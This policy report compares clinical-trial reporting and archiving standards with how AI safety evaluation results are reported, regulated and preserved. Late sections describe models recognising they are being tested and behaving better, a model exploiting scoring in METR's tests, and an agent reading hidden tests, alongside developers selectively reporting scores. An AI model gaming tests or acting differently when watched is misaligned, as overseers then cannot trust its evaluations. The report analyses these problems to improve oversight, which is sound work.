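FDA still announces new checks before applying them. In May 2021 it said it would raise the severity of a missing file to high, starting in March 2022. Three rules in the current specification have no effective date yet, so companies can read them but FDA doesn't apply them.

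The agency's 2026 assessment reports nearly 100 percent compliance for the types of application that must use eCTD. This figure measures compliance with the submission format and is little indication of the quality of the submitted data.

Compulsory formats are also slow to replace. FDA has accepted new applications in version 4.0 of eCTD since September 2024. In June 2026, companies still couldn't move existing applications from version 3.2.2, because the software needed more work. FDA therefore has to run both versions.

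### Registering a trial before the result is known

Automatic checks can find gaps in a submission but not a study that the company never mentioned. Trial registration deals with that problem. US law requires sponsors to register most drug trials after the first phase on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public website, within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. They generally have to post the results there within a year of the last measurement for the main outcome, but they can delay this in some cases, such as while a product awaits its first approval.

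A company that dislikes its results can still miss the deadline, but the entry remains, and anyone can see that the results are overdue.

AI developers could hide unfavourable tests in the same way that drug companies once could hide trials. Suppose a developer has five sets of 100 virology questions, all equally hard, and its model would get 60 percent right on average. Chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of

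√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.049,

or 4.9 percentage points. The lowest of five scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, which is about 54 percent. If a score below 60 counts as evidence of safety, the developer could run all five sets and submit only the lowest score. The file would be complete and accurate. A regulator would need to know beforehand that there were five tests.

### One adverse event, one message

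While a trial is still running, companies have to report that a drug may have hurt someone. If a participant in the blood-pressure trial faints and is hospitalized, and the drug is the suspected cause, the sponsor has to send a report about that one event.

Sponsors used to send IND safety reports as PDF files inside an eCTD submission. FDA called reviewing and tracking them "inefficient and labor intensive" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2024, *FDA shifts IND safety reporting over to FAERS in finalized guidance*). Someone had to read each PDF to learn which drug and reaction it concerned.

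E2B(R3), ICH's message format for a single case, has separate fields for these details, including the patient's age, the suspected drug, the reaction (as a MedDRA term) and the outcome. The company's safety database sends the message directly to FDA's, where staff can count all the fainting cases for one drug without opening a document. FDA began accepting reports from trials in this format in April 2024 and has required it from commercial sponsors since 1 April 2026. In 2025, when the format was still optional, FDA received more than 50,000 of these reports, about one for every nine submissions to the drug centre.

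According to FDA, companies could use the previous version of the format for drugs already on the market until 30 September 2026. From 1 October, the new version was compulsory for reports sent through the electronic gateway. Companies that type their reports into FDA's web portal did not have to change anything, so a small company can comply without building a database connection.

AI developers also have incidents to report. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, gives deadlines of two days if a model seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure and five days if there is a serious cybersecurity breach. Two days is too short for a thorough report, so a short message with fixed fields, followed by a fuller account, would suit these cases.

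### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models are capable enough to pose "systemic risks", such as large-scale harm to public safety. Companies can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show how they comply, although following it isn't conclusive proof. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces the final text of July 2025.

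By the time they put a model on the market, signatories must give a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report must justify the decision to release the model and include all evaluation results relevant to the systemic risks. For each evaluation, the signatory describes the tasks, scoring and elicitation, and compares the scores with any existing human baselines.

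The Code also requires some instance-level data. Companies must include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. Five samples can expose a gross fault. They would have revealed Pythia's empty answers on HELM immediately. But if a fault affects 5 percent of the answers, the chance of seeing it in five samples is only

1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.23.

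The measure doesn't specify how companies should draw the random samples, so a company could keep redrawing until it gets a favorable set. If a model behaves badly in 20 percent of its transcripts, a random draw of five has a 33 percent chance (0.8⁵) of containing no bad ones, and the company would need about three draws on average to get such a set. The AI Office could prevent this by asking for a numbered list of all transcripts and choosing the five numbers itself.

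Companies can deliver the report through a public link or a secure channel chosen by the AI Office. They have to update it at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions, and each update needs a version number, a date and a list of changes. The measures on Model Reports don't specify a file format, so a PDF with scores in tables would be acceptable. AI Office staff would then have to copy out the scores to compare two companies.

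The European Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on these models in August 2026. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission can demand access to a model and test it, or appoint independent experts to do so. This access can include the weights, the source code and everything the company's own employees can access.

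This power makes good records more important for both the Commission and the company. If the Commission's experts scored 70 percent on a virology test for which the company had reported 55, they would need the company's prompts, harness and safeguard settings to explain the difference. The company might also need the experts' records, because the Commission can order it to switch off any logging that would track the tests, which would leave only the experts with a full record of what they did.

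The regulation does prescribe a format for a company's reply when the Commission sends it preliminary findings that could lead to a fine. The reply can be at most 50 A4 pages, with 12-point text, margins of 2.5 centimetres and no more than 4,700 characters per page. CCIA Europe's *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026), from a technology trade association, objected that a 50-page limit would be too rigid for complex technical cases and asked for waivers. The final text keeps the limit but doesn't count annexes that serve purely as evidence, so a company could presumably attach its evaluation logs.

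Under another clause, a file doesn't count as received if the Commission can't use it, if it contains malware, or if its electronic signature can't be verified, though the sender gets a chance to fix it. FDA has a similar rule. A results file with half its settings missing would probably still count as received, since anyone could open it.

The confidentiality rules come closer to what an evaluation format needs. The Commission can require a company to justify each confidentiality claim, supply a redacted version and briefly describe every redacted passage. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential.

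### What American states require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The report must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risks and the results. Because summaries are enough, a developer can meet this requirement without publishing the answer to any test question. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days.

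New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. A developer that has to report the same incident in both states and in the EU could therefore face three deadlines. Developers would save work if all three authorities accepted the same fields.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. An auditor needs to see how a developer reached its conclusions, and item-level results would presumably be more useful for this than a published summary. Audits could therefore create demand for standard records even if developers never send those records to the state.

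### How MLPerf enforces a format without a law

Chip makers already voluntarily submit AI test results in a fixed format to MLPerf, a set of benchmarks for how fast computer systems train and run AI models. MLCommons, an industry consortium, publishes new results several times a year.

In the May 2024 version of its rules, MLCommons specifies a submission's folders and files in detail. One file describes the system, and most of its fields require a "meaningful response", including those for the number and type of chips, the memory and the exact software version. Other folders contain the code, settings and logs. For inference tests, a standard program has to produce the logs, so companies can't choose what to record.

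Some MLPerf accuracy logs are too large to submit whole, so companies shorten them with a prescribed tool and keep the originals in case reviewers ask for them. Under the EU's Code, companies similarly submit a few samples at first and more on request, but only MLPerf's rules explicitly require them to keep the rest.

A submission then goes through several checks:

1. The company runs a checking program on its files and uploads them.
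2. Software verifies the submission and reports any errors.
3. Each company reviews at least one other company's submission and can file objections that cite the offending lines of code and the rule.
4. A committee that includes every submitting company settles the objections, by vote if necessary.
5. The company fixes the problem, moves to a division with looser rules or withdraws.

MLCommons' *Submission Generation* describes a largely automated version of the first two steps. The sample schedule in the 2024 rules allows 26 days from submission to publication.

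Companies review their direct competitors, so they have a strong incentive to look for mistakes. Because they also have an incentive to exaggerate those mistakes, the committee can waive faults that change performance by less than 2 percent and don't affect the ranking.

MLPerf also lets a company submit results for a chip that isn't yet on sale, but the company has to submit the chip again once customers can get it. If it doesn't, or if the chip is slower than first reported, the early result becomes invalid. A similar rule could be useful for AI developers, who sometimes test a version of a model that differs from the one they release.

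MLCommons enforces all this through its trademark. Its *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require a company that publishes an MLPerf result without review to disclose that the result is unverified. Only members and test partners can submit results for review, which probably deters some small organisations.

Participation in MLPerf Inference is healthy, though its exact level is unclear. *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (insideHPC, 2025) reports a record 27 participants. *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* (Kanter, 2026) reports a new record of 24 organisations for the next round, so the two counts must use different methods.

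But a voluntary scheme can't make anyone take part. Kim's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* reports that Google didn't submit its current chip for version 6.0 and that only Nvidia submitted results for every model. The chip makers that took part chose different configurations and scenarios. The fixed format made these differences visible but couldn't remove them, so The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) describes the results as only partly comparable.

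MLPerf's peer review would also be hard to copy for safety evaluations. Chip makers can show each other their code in confidence for a few weeks, but an AI developer couldn't safely show a competitor its private test questions, such as those about pathogens. Government institutes or vetted auditors would have to do the reviewing.

### The case for a required format

The four sets of rules differ in what they demand:

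| Rules | File format for results | Item-level data |
|---|---|---|
| FDA | Yes | Yes, for every participant |
| EU Code, Model Report | No | At least five samples per evaluation |
| EU implementing regulation | No, only a page layout for replies to findings | No, but the Commission can run its own tests |
| MLPerf | Yes | Yes, though companies may shorten large logs |

The best argument for requiring a format is that it would make it easier for regulators to compare companies. Suppose the AI Office wants to know which companies tested for biological risks with the safeguards switched off. If Model Reports are written in prose, someone has to read every report and interpret phrases such as "helpful-only model". A program could list the answers in seconds if the format had a required field for this, and could also list the companies that left it blank.

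A standard format should speed up review, although the evidence is thin. The FDA's complaint about PDF safety reports supports this, but it concerned tens of thousands of short, similar reports. The AI Office receives far fewer Model Reports, and the hard part of reviewing them is judging whether a test was any good. A standard format would reduce clerical work but would not help with most of the expert work.

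A standard format would reduce only some selective omissions. Regulators could see that a developer had left out the number of attempts or a confidence interval, but not that it had run five virology tests and reported only one. They could detect unreported tests only if developers registered evaluations before running them, as drug companies register trials. Registering every evaluation would be awkward, because developers run many informal tests while they build a model, and nobody would benefit from a public entry for each. Registration could be limited to the tests that a developer intends to cite in its decision to release the model.

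### The case for waiting

Evaluation methods are still changing quickly, and a required format could make wrong assumptions hard to correct. Every Eval Ever, for example, allows only one model per record. If a law required that version, developers whose products combine several models would have to file misleading records until the legislature amended the law.

FDA's catalogue shows how to avoid part of this problem. The law can require developers to use a listed format, and an agency can maintain the list. But an agency can be slow too, as FDA has been in replacing XPT and moving to the new eCTD. Even a bad format is hard to replace once thousands of people have built tools around it.

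Gaming is a more serious worry, and Canada's guidance warns that rigid templates could encourage it. A developer could fill every field with plausible values, knowing the file would pass. It could also focus on the fields that regulators check and neglect the quality of the test. MLPerf limits the first problem by having a standard program write the logs, and a regulator could likewise ask for logs straight from the harness. A determined developer could still edit them, so regulators would still need inspections and penalties for false information.

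These objections also apply to prose. A developer can fill a PDF with vague assurances just as easily, and those assurances are harder to find because no program can search for them.

A required format would be most burdensome for small evaluators, such as a university group that tests a model with its own code. Under the EU Code and California's law, the developer does the reporting, so a small evaluator would have to use the format only if the developer or regulator passed the requirement on, which could easily happen. Regulators can reduce the burden with a web form like FDA's portal and free converters for the common harnesses. The Code already allows small and medium-sized companies to give less detail in their reports.

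Regulators have good reason to require a small set of fields soon and leave the rest optional. Whatever method an evaluator uses, a reader needs the model version, the number of questions and attempts, the safeguards, the harness and the score. Regulators could add fields for agents and other new kinds of test once evaluators agree on how to record them. Like the FDA, they could first publish the checks, then measure how many files fail, and only later reject files.

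### Why a regulator can be stricter than an archive

Every Eval Ever accepts records that lack most of their settings, while the FDA rejects an application if one file is missing. Both policies make sense because the senders' circumstances differ.

When FDA rejects a submission because a file is missing, the drug company usually has the file or can produce it, and it fixes the problem within days or weeks because it wants approval. Someone who copies a score from a 2023 paper into a research database can't find out the sampling temperature. If the database rejected the record for lacking that value, nobody would supply it, and the score would be lost as well.

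Omissions also affect regulators differently from researchers. A researcher can exclude 500 records that don't give the sampling temperature, but a regulator has to reach a decision about one particular model and can't substitute another company's results. The company may also have left out a detail on purpose because it would show that a test was too easy.

Rejection, however, is a weaker threat for AI developers than for drug companies. A drug company can't sell its product until FDA approves it. Under the EU Code, a company has to deliver its Model Report by the time of release but doesn't have to wait for approval. It can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version first and the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith. If the AI Office rejected a file, the model could stay on the market while the company corrected it. The Commission would have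 to rely on fines or, in urgent cases, an order that keeps the model off the market.

A regulator could therefore use graded responses, as FDA does. For a safety evaluation, they might look like this:

| Problem in the file | Response |
|---|---|
| The model version, the score or the number of questions is missing | Reject the file |
| The item results are missing and the developer gives no reason | Reject the file |
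| The item scores don't average to the reported score | Accept the file and demand an explanation |
| An optional setting is missing | Accept the file with a warning |

Regulators should accept "not recorded" for settings that the developer can't recover, at least at first. Rejecting it would encourage developers to invent values, and an invented temperature is worse than a missing one because nobody can tell that it is wrong. Regulators could accept the phrase for old evaluations and refuse it for those that began after a fixed date, much as FDA ties its requirements to a study's start date.

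## Archiving results, test items and models

A regulator may have to reopen a file years after accepting it, for example because a model that passed a safety test later helped someone cause harm. By then, the people and software that produced the result may be gone. An archive should still let an investigator do four things:

| Task | What the archive needs |
|---|---|
| Confirm that a file hasn't changed | A checksum, the name of the method that computed it, and a copy of both somewhere else |
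| Read the file without the original software | A plain-text format such as JSON, with a description of every field |
| Score the outputs again | All outputs in full, the correct answers, and the grader |
| Rerun the test | The questions, the harness and the programs it depends on, the settings, and the model |

Evaluators can lose access to files they left on someone else's service. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for both its Evals dashboard, where customers ran their own tests, and a service that stored customers' prompts for reuse. After that, a log containing only a stored prompt's identifier could no longer be used to retrieve the wording, so an archive has to contain the text itself.

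Even small programs can affect a rerun. An update to the pandas library made HELM draw different questions from the same table. ITU's *Artificial intelligence for health evaluation considerations* (2023), from a joint group of the International Telecommunication Union and the World Health Organization, proposes that developers submit each model with a machine-readable list of the operating system, its version and every package the program needs. An evaluation archive could store the same kind of list for the harness.

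### How long drug companies keep their records

A drug company keeps a trial master file, the documents an inspector can use to check how staff ran a trial and whether its data are reliable. EU law requires the company and the clinical investigators to archive this file for at least 25 years after the trial ends. In the United States, the company generally has to keep its records for two years after the FDA approves the drug. If the FDA never approves it, the two years start once the company has stopped supplying the drug for trials and has told the FDA.

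For a trial that ended in 2020 and led to approval in 2024, the US retention period would end in 2026 and the EU period in 2045. The EU rules also require the file's contents to stay complete and legible, any alteration to be traceable, and any new owner to take over the duty to keep the file.

The EU's Code of Practice for AI models sets a retention period of ten years after release for descriptions of the evaluations and their results, so a company could presumably comply without keeping the transcripts.

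Inspectors can see the master file, but outside researchers who want to reanalyse participants' data usually have to apply. Many do so through Vivli, a non-profit platform launched in 2018. The company or an independent panel reviews each research proposal. Successful applicants sign a data use agreement and often have to work in a secure computing environment, from which they can take their results but not the patients' records. Companies remove names before sharing the data, but a rare diagnosis combined with an age and a hospital can still identify someone.

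The same arrangement would suit private test questions and sensitive transcripts. A researcher could check an answer key inside the secure environment and publish the number of errors without taking a copy of the questions.

### Correcting a record that nobody may change

Once the maintainers of Every Eval Ever accept a record, nobody is supposed to edit it, because earlier analyses may depend on it. Batzner and colleagues propose other ways to deal with errors and updates:

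- **Correction:** the contributor files a new record. The old one stays and gets a field, superseded_by, that points to the new one.
- **Retraction:** the faulty record stays, with a flag and a brief reason.
- **New schema version:** old records remain valid under the version in which contributors submitted them.

The project drafted these rules before it had any dispute over data, so they are untested. Version 0.2.2 has no top-level field for a correction or retraction, so the flags would have to go in the free-form details, which a program may not check. If a model has scores of 70 and 72 and a retracted score of 20, a program that misses the flag reports an average of 54 instead of 71.

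Adding a flag also changes the file, which is awkward for records that are not supposed to change. Separate correction and retraction notices, each pointing to the record it concerns, would leave the original unchanged and any checksum of it valid. Users would need to download the notices along with the records.

The maintainers also have to decide what counts as an error. When two runs are both methodologically valid, they keep both scores, as they do for LLaMA 65B. Pythia's zeros on HELM are harder to classify, because they came from a software fault but are also the scores that HELM produced with those settings. Retraction seems right given the purpose of the test, though a strict archivist might keep the scores and add a warning.

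Batzner and colleagues describe a hypothetical dispute in which an agent's developers complain that a leaderboard used an outdated harness, and another contributor replies that the score was the official one at the time. The maintainers would keep the record, mark it as disputed, link to the discussion and invite the developers to submit a new run.

If an item file doesn't match the checksum in the main record, comparing the file's row count with the one in the record helps to explain why. If the record lists 14,000 rows and the file has 9,000, the download was probably interrupted. If the row counts match, someone may have edited the answers.

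### Storage is cheap for text

Batzner and colleagues' cost estimate also gives a rough idea of how much space the item files would take up. They assume 230,000 evaluations with about 120,000 tokens each, before any grading by a model. At roughly four bytes per token, that is

230,000 × 120,000 × 4 bytes = 110 gigabytes,

which fits on an ordinary laptop. If storage costs two cents per gigabyte a month, keeping it all would cost about $26 a year. Rerunning everything with a mid-priced model would cost about $221,000, by their estimate.

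Agent transcripts take more space, and how much depends heavily on how the harness writes them. Suppose an agent attempts 500 tasks, takes 200 steps on each and adds 500 tokens per step. The text comes to 50 million tokens, or 200 megabytes, if it is stored once. If the harness saves every request in full, each step's text appears about 100 times on average, and the log grows to 20 gigabytes. Screenshots and copies of the sandbox can add much more.

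Some groups already publish material at this level of detail. SWE-bench, a test of software repair, has a public repository with a directory for each submission, and HELM releases its item-level results. Batzner and colleagues also work with two projects that share results publicly, one for item-level data in general and one for the output of Inspect. For text, cost is therefore not a good reason to keep only the final score.

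### When the model is no longer available

Even a perfect record doesn't help with a rerun if the developer has withdrawn the model. Most leading models run only on their developers' servers or those of cloud companies, and they don't stay there long. The table compares the date in a version's name with the date on which the developer withdrew it from its programming interface (API) or planned to. The dates come from OpenAI's list and from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*:

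| Version | Date in its name | Withdrawal from the API | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19 February 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 12 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 22 October 2024 | 19 February 2026 | 16 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 20 |
| GPT-4o, last listed version | 20 November 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 26 |

A company that keeps its evaluation documents for ten years will therefore still have them long after outsiders have lost access to the model. Access through an app can end even sooner. OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT in February 2026 while the API stayed unchanged. Anyone who had tested the ChatGPT product, with its own system prompt, could then no longer repeat the test in the app.

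Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it withdraws a public model. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and three for specialised versions, but may withdraw previews after about two weeks. Its list shows only three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, although neither looks like a specialised version. OpenAI also makes an exception for safety and compliance concerns, which may be the cases investigators want to examine.

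Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that the company withdraws models because the cost and complexity of keeping them available grow roughly in proportion to their number. The company acknowledges that withdrawal restricts research on past models. It promises to keep the weights of all publicly released models, and of future models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists.

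This promise is useful because nobody can recreate deleted weights, but it doesn't give outside auditors any right to use the preserved ones. Anthropic has gone further for Claude Opus 3. It retired the model in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its app and, on request, through the API, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic intends to approve requests liberally but hasn't committed to similar access for other models.

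In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi repeats the objection that Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights lasts only as long as the company does, and suggests arranging for someone else to take over the weights. EU law already addresses this problem for clinical trial master files by passing the duty to keep them to any new owner.

OpenAI does not commit to keeping model weights in its deprecation policy. Under the policy, some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a model is shut down, which suggests that the company keeps at least some old models for a while. A university group probably could not afford dedicated capacity.

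Weights alone don't guarantee a faithful rerun either, because the serving software can change the answers, as it did with Pythia. To repeat a test of a commercial model, the developer would also have to keep the serving software, the system prompt and any separate filters that blocked dangerous requests.

Rescoring can fail for the same reason if another model did the grading. An evaluator who used GPT-4o to grade essays in 2025 may not be able to rerun the same grader on a disputed essay in 2027. An open-weight grader avoids this, because the archive can store a copy. Otherwise, a later evaluator can grade both the old and the new outputs with a new model. That gives a fair comparison but doesn't show whether the old grades were right.

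The notice period is the last chance to collect evidence from the old model. An evaluator could use it to repeat the most important tests several times, save every output, and run the replacement model on the same questions. Later readers could then rescore the answers and compare the two models. They couldn't run new tests on the old model, for example to see whether it would have refused a request that was worded differently.

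### When the questions leak

If an archive publishes test questions, developers can train models on them, either deliberately or by accident when they collect text from the web. Training on the questions inflates later scores.

The easiest remedy is a canary string, a long random code that benchmark makers put in every file. Developers can search their training data for the code and remove any document that contains it. Outsiders can also ask a model to complete the code, and if it does, it has almost certainly seen a document containing it. But filtering only works if developers choose to do it, and people who copy a question into a forum post usually leave out the code, so a model that can't complete the code may still have seen the questions.

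Benchmark makers can instead publish some questions and hold back the rest. Readers see what the test is like, and a model that does much better on the public questions may have trained on them. Detecting this takes many questions. Suppose a model scores 80 percent on 100 public questions and 70 percent on 100 private ones. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.8 × 0.2/100 + 0.7 × 0.3/100) = 0.061,

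or 6.1 percentage points, so a gap of 10 points could easily be chance. With 500 questions in each set, the standard error falls to 2.7 points, and chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

The two sets also have to be equally hard. GPT-5.6 Sol did better on the public games of ARC-AGI-3 than in the headline result, but the public games may be easier. Benchmark makers can avoid this problem by writing all the questions, then choosing at random which to publish.

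Scores can also leak information about secret questions. ITU warns that developers can fit a model to hidden data by submitting it repeatedly and keeping the changes that raise the score. Suppose a test has 500 hidden questions, and a developer submits 20 versions of a model that would each get 70 percent right on average. Each score has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points due to chance, and the best of 20 independent scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the developer can expect a top score of nearly 74 percent without any improvement in the model. ITU wants administrators to be able to limit the number of submissions.

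### Letting a third party run the test

ITU's group proposes that a trusted third party hold the questions and run the tests. Its report is informative and sets no binding requirements, but it works through three designs in unusual detail:

| Design | What moves | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Closed platform | The model goes to the third party | Developers may be unwilling or unable to hand it over |
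| Interface | The questions go to the developer's computers | The developer can keep them |
| Federated platform | The model goes to each data holder, such as a hospital | Data holders could copy the model or tamper with the data |

A developer uploads a trained model to the closed platform, which runs it on a computer with no connection to the internet or to other submissions. The model receives the questions without the answers. A separate program, which the model can't influence, compares the model's outputs with the answer key, and the developer receives the scores. Error messages have to be worded so that they reveal nothing about the questions. ITU would hide the questions as well as the answers because a developer who had the questions could pay experts to answer them and then train a model on those answers.

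ITU acknowledges that companies can't always submit commercial products, because these may contain trade secrets and be hard to package for another computer. This is a serious limitation for the largest language models, whose developers are unlikely to upload their weights to an outside platform.

The interface design lets developers keep their models, but it shows them the test questions, so each set can be used only once. ITU concludes that evaluators would need new questions every time and would have to test all competing models at the same time. Otherwise, a company could enter one model to collect the questions and train another on them. Most tests of hosted models use this kind of interface, so developers can often see questions that are withheld from the public. A contract can forbid the developer to store them, but the evaluator can't easily check whether the developer complies.

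With a federated platform, patient data never leave the hospital. However, a hospital with a stake in one of the models could subtly alter the images to make the test harder for competing models. The organiser has to make sure that nobody interferes with the data and that every model gets the same test.

In July 2026 the US agency NIST launched AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme that puts part of this idea into practice. Data providers contribute unpublished datasets and learn how leading models perform on them. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests, all combining images and text: 641 items on controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices), 10,000 on variants in the human genome, and 3,000 on recognising public safety emergencies.

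NIST posts the results of every submitted system with the name of the organisation behind it. A developer therefore cannot submit a model and then hide a bad score, although it can still avoid the test. NIST (2026) says the published results will include the dataset, task, metric, score and uncertainty, but does not mention individual answers. Without these, outsiders who suspect a mistake in the answer key would have to rely on NIST to check it.

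It is not entirely clear how well NIST can protect the material. NIST's *FAQs* say it will treat submitted data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material. However, the road map lists sufficient security for such data as an aim for the finished programme. NIST also requires models to work with its API, but does not make clear whether a company could take part while keeping its model on its own servers. If it could, the test would have the same weakness as ITU's interface design.

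A company that provides test data could also provide models. It would already have the questions for its own test, so NIST should at least disclose the connection or exclude the company's models from that test. NIST warns against assuming that a model will perform similarly on new data and tasks.

Once evaluators stop using a test, the archive can publish the questions and answer key, unless the questions are hazardous, so that anyone can check the key for errors. Models trained after the release may have been trained on the questions, but older models can't have learned them from it. If a developer has kept the weights of the model that was originally tested, it could let an auditor rerun the test on that model using the published questions.

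## Which clinical standards transfer to AI evaluations and which do not

Clinical standards cover a study from its plan to its final report. AI evaluators have counterparts to most of them, but few of these counterparts do the whole job:

| Clinical standard | Nearest AI counterpart | Match | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDASH collection forms | Harness logs | Partial | Both capture data at the source, but CDASH forms share field names, while each harness saves its own selection |
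| SDTM tables | Instance-level data | Close | Both have a row for each observation, with identifiers and the original value |
| ADaM tables | Aggregate results | Partial | Both contain numbers for analysis, but ADaM keeps a row for each participant and a pointer to the source |
| Define-XML | Metric definitions | Partial | A metric definition explains what a score means but not how to recalculate it |
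| NCI's term lists and MedDRA | Model and benchmark identifiers | Partial | Software matches names after people have used them, and no institution issues them |
| Machine-readable protocol (M11, USDM) | Evaluation plan | Missing | Some evaluators register plans, but in prose that a program can't compare with the results |
| CONSORT | STREAM | Close | Both list what a written report must contain |

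The last pairing comes from McCaslin and colleagues, who cite CONSORT as a precedent for STREAM. The other six pairings and all the ratings are this report's own analysis, not an official mapping.

Instance-level data resembles SDTM in layout and, like SDTM, can keep the collected result beside the standardised one. For example, an item file can keep a model's full answer, such as "I'd go with D", beside the extracted letter D, so anyone who suspects that a program extracted the wrong letter can check.

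ADaM is a weaker match, because an aggregate result is more like a table in a trial's final report. Between the item file and the headline score, evaluators need a table of the decisions they made about each attempt. For an agent that made four attempts at two programming tasks, it might look like this:

| Task | Attempt | Grader's score | Score for analysis | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
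| 17 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| 17 | 2 | 1 | 0 | The agent read the hidden tests |
| 18 | 1 | None | Left out | The connection failed |
| 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 | |

The grader's scores average 67 percent, and the scores for analysis average 33 percent. In Every Eval Ever, a contributor would have to file these as separate metrics and put the reasons in the free-form details.

A counterpart to Define-XML would describe the 33 percent as the mean of the fourth column over the attempts that count. A reader can use Batzner and colleagues' metric block to tell whether 33 percent is good, but not to recalculate it.

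The evaluation plan is missing partly by choice. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) leaves commitments made before a run to separate preregistration systems, and argues that fields for information evaluators don't publish would discourage people from using the cards. That is sensible for a database of existing scores, but anyone looking for unreported tests needs a plan that gives each test an identifier, and result files that include the same identifier. A program could then list every planned test that has no result.

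Clinical researchers are still connecting their own standards. In *Why Clinical Data Standards Matter In An AI-Driven World* (2026), CDISC board member Illis describes 360i, a CDISC initiative that aims to link formerly separate standards from a study's design to its submission. AI evaluators have far fewer old files to convert, so they could build in these links from the start.

### Test items are not patients

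SDTM is designed for studies whose subjects are people or animals. Trials usually give each treatment to a different group of people, because one drug's effects can linger and distort a test of the next.

In an AI evaluation, either the model or the question could count as the subject. A test of 500 questions has a sample size of one if the subject is the model, and 500 if it is the question. In the second case, each subject can receive every "treatment" with no after-effects.

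This makes comparisons between models much more precise. Suppose model A gets 70 percent of 500 questions right and model B gets 74 percent. If they had answered different questions, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.70 × 0.30/500 + 0.74 × 0.26/500) = 0.028,

or 2.8 percentage points, and a gap of 4 points could easily be chance. Now suppose they answered the same questions, and that B alone was right on b = 30 of them and A alone on c = 10. With n for the number of questions, the standard error is

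√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(40 − 20²/500) / 500 = 0.0125.

The gap is now more than three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. An analyst can do this calculation only if both files use the same identifier for the same question.

The format also needs an identifier for anything that several questions share, such as a passage of text, because ten questions about one passage are more like ten readings from one patient than one reading from each of ten patients.

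### Scores are often lower bounds

A clinical trial's protocol fixes the dose, and the company wants patients to take that dose properly because it wants the drug to work. In a test for dangerous capabilities, the evaluator decides how much effort to put into eliciting them, and the developer may be happy with a low score. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations can't establish upper bounds on capabilities. A model that fails with one prompt might succeed with a better one.

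A format should hold a series of results at different levels of effort. Suppose an agent solves 20 percent of tasks on a budget of $1 per task, 31 percent on $4 and 43 percent on $16. The score is still rising at the highest budget, so an agent given $64 per task could solve more than 43 percent. A series of 41, 43 and 43 percent would suggest that a larger budget would add little, although better tools could still raise the score. Drug companies record similar series when they look for the right dose, so this clinical practice is worth copying.

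Each result also needs a field stating whether the evaluator considers it a lower bound. Software can't fill this in, because contamination and cheating push scores up. The permitted values should include "direction unclear".

### A drug can't recognise a trial

Patients and doctors react to being studied, so clinical trials often hide who is getting the drug, which is called blinding. The drug itself doesn't react, but the product in an AI evaluation may. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, mention the concern that training might encourage advanced models to behave well in tests but not in actual use. Models can also exploit the scoring, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests.

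Blinding is difficult in AI evaluations because the model has to read the test. Evaluators can make the tasks more realistic, but they can't be sure the model will treat them as real. The item file should therefore flag where the model mentions being tested, as well as where it cheats.

Such flags can change how people read a result. Suppose a model refuses 160 of 200 harmful requests, or 80 percent. In 40 of the transcripts it mentions that it is probably being tested, and it refuses all 40 of those requests. It refuses 120 of the other 160, or 75 percent. The 75 percent figure is probably the better guide to ordinary use, but it may still be too high, because a model can recognize a possible test without mentioning it.

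Reuel and colleagues' reporting framework lists "contamination, gaming & awareness" among the matters to deal with before a run. Evaluators can plan for these problems at that stage, but they will find many cases only in the transcripts, so the results need fields for them too.

### The product keeps changing

A drug company can spend years on trials because the molecule does not change during them. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approval regulation of advanced AI, notes that regulators may take up to 30 days to review each phase of a drug's trials before that phase starts, and that each phase depends on the results of the last. Training a frontier model, by contrast, typically takes several months, and developers can then change the model, its scaffold or its safeguards within weeks.

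Medical devices are a closer precedent than drugs because manufacturers do modify them. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) explains that the FDA can approve a device faster if it is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one, called the predicate. The weakness of this system is predicate creep, in which many small changes, each harmless on its own, add up to a quite different device.

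The same could happen with a model. Suppose a developer repeats its full safety tests only when an update lowers the refusal rate for harmful requests by more than 2 percentage points. Ten updates that each lower the rate by 1 point would take it from 95 to 85 percent without triggering a retest. A record that names only the previous version would not show this. The record should also name the last fully tested version and list the changes since then.

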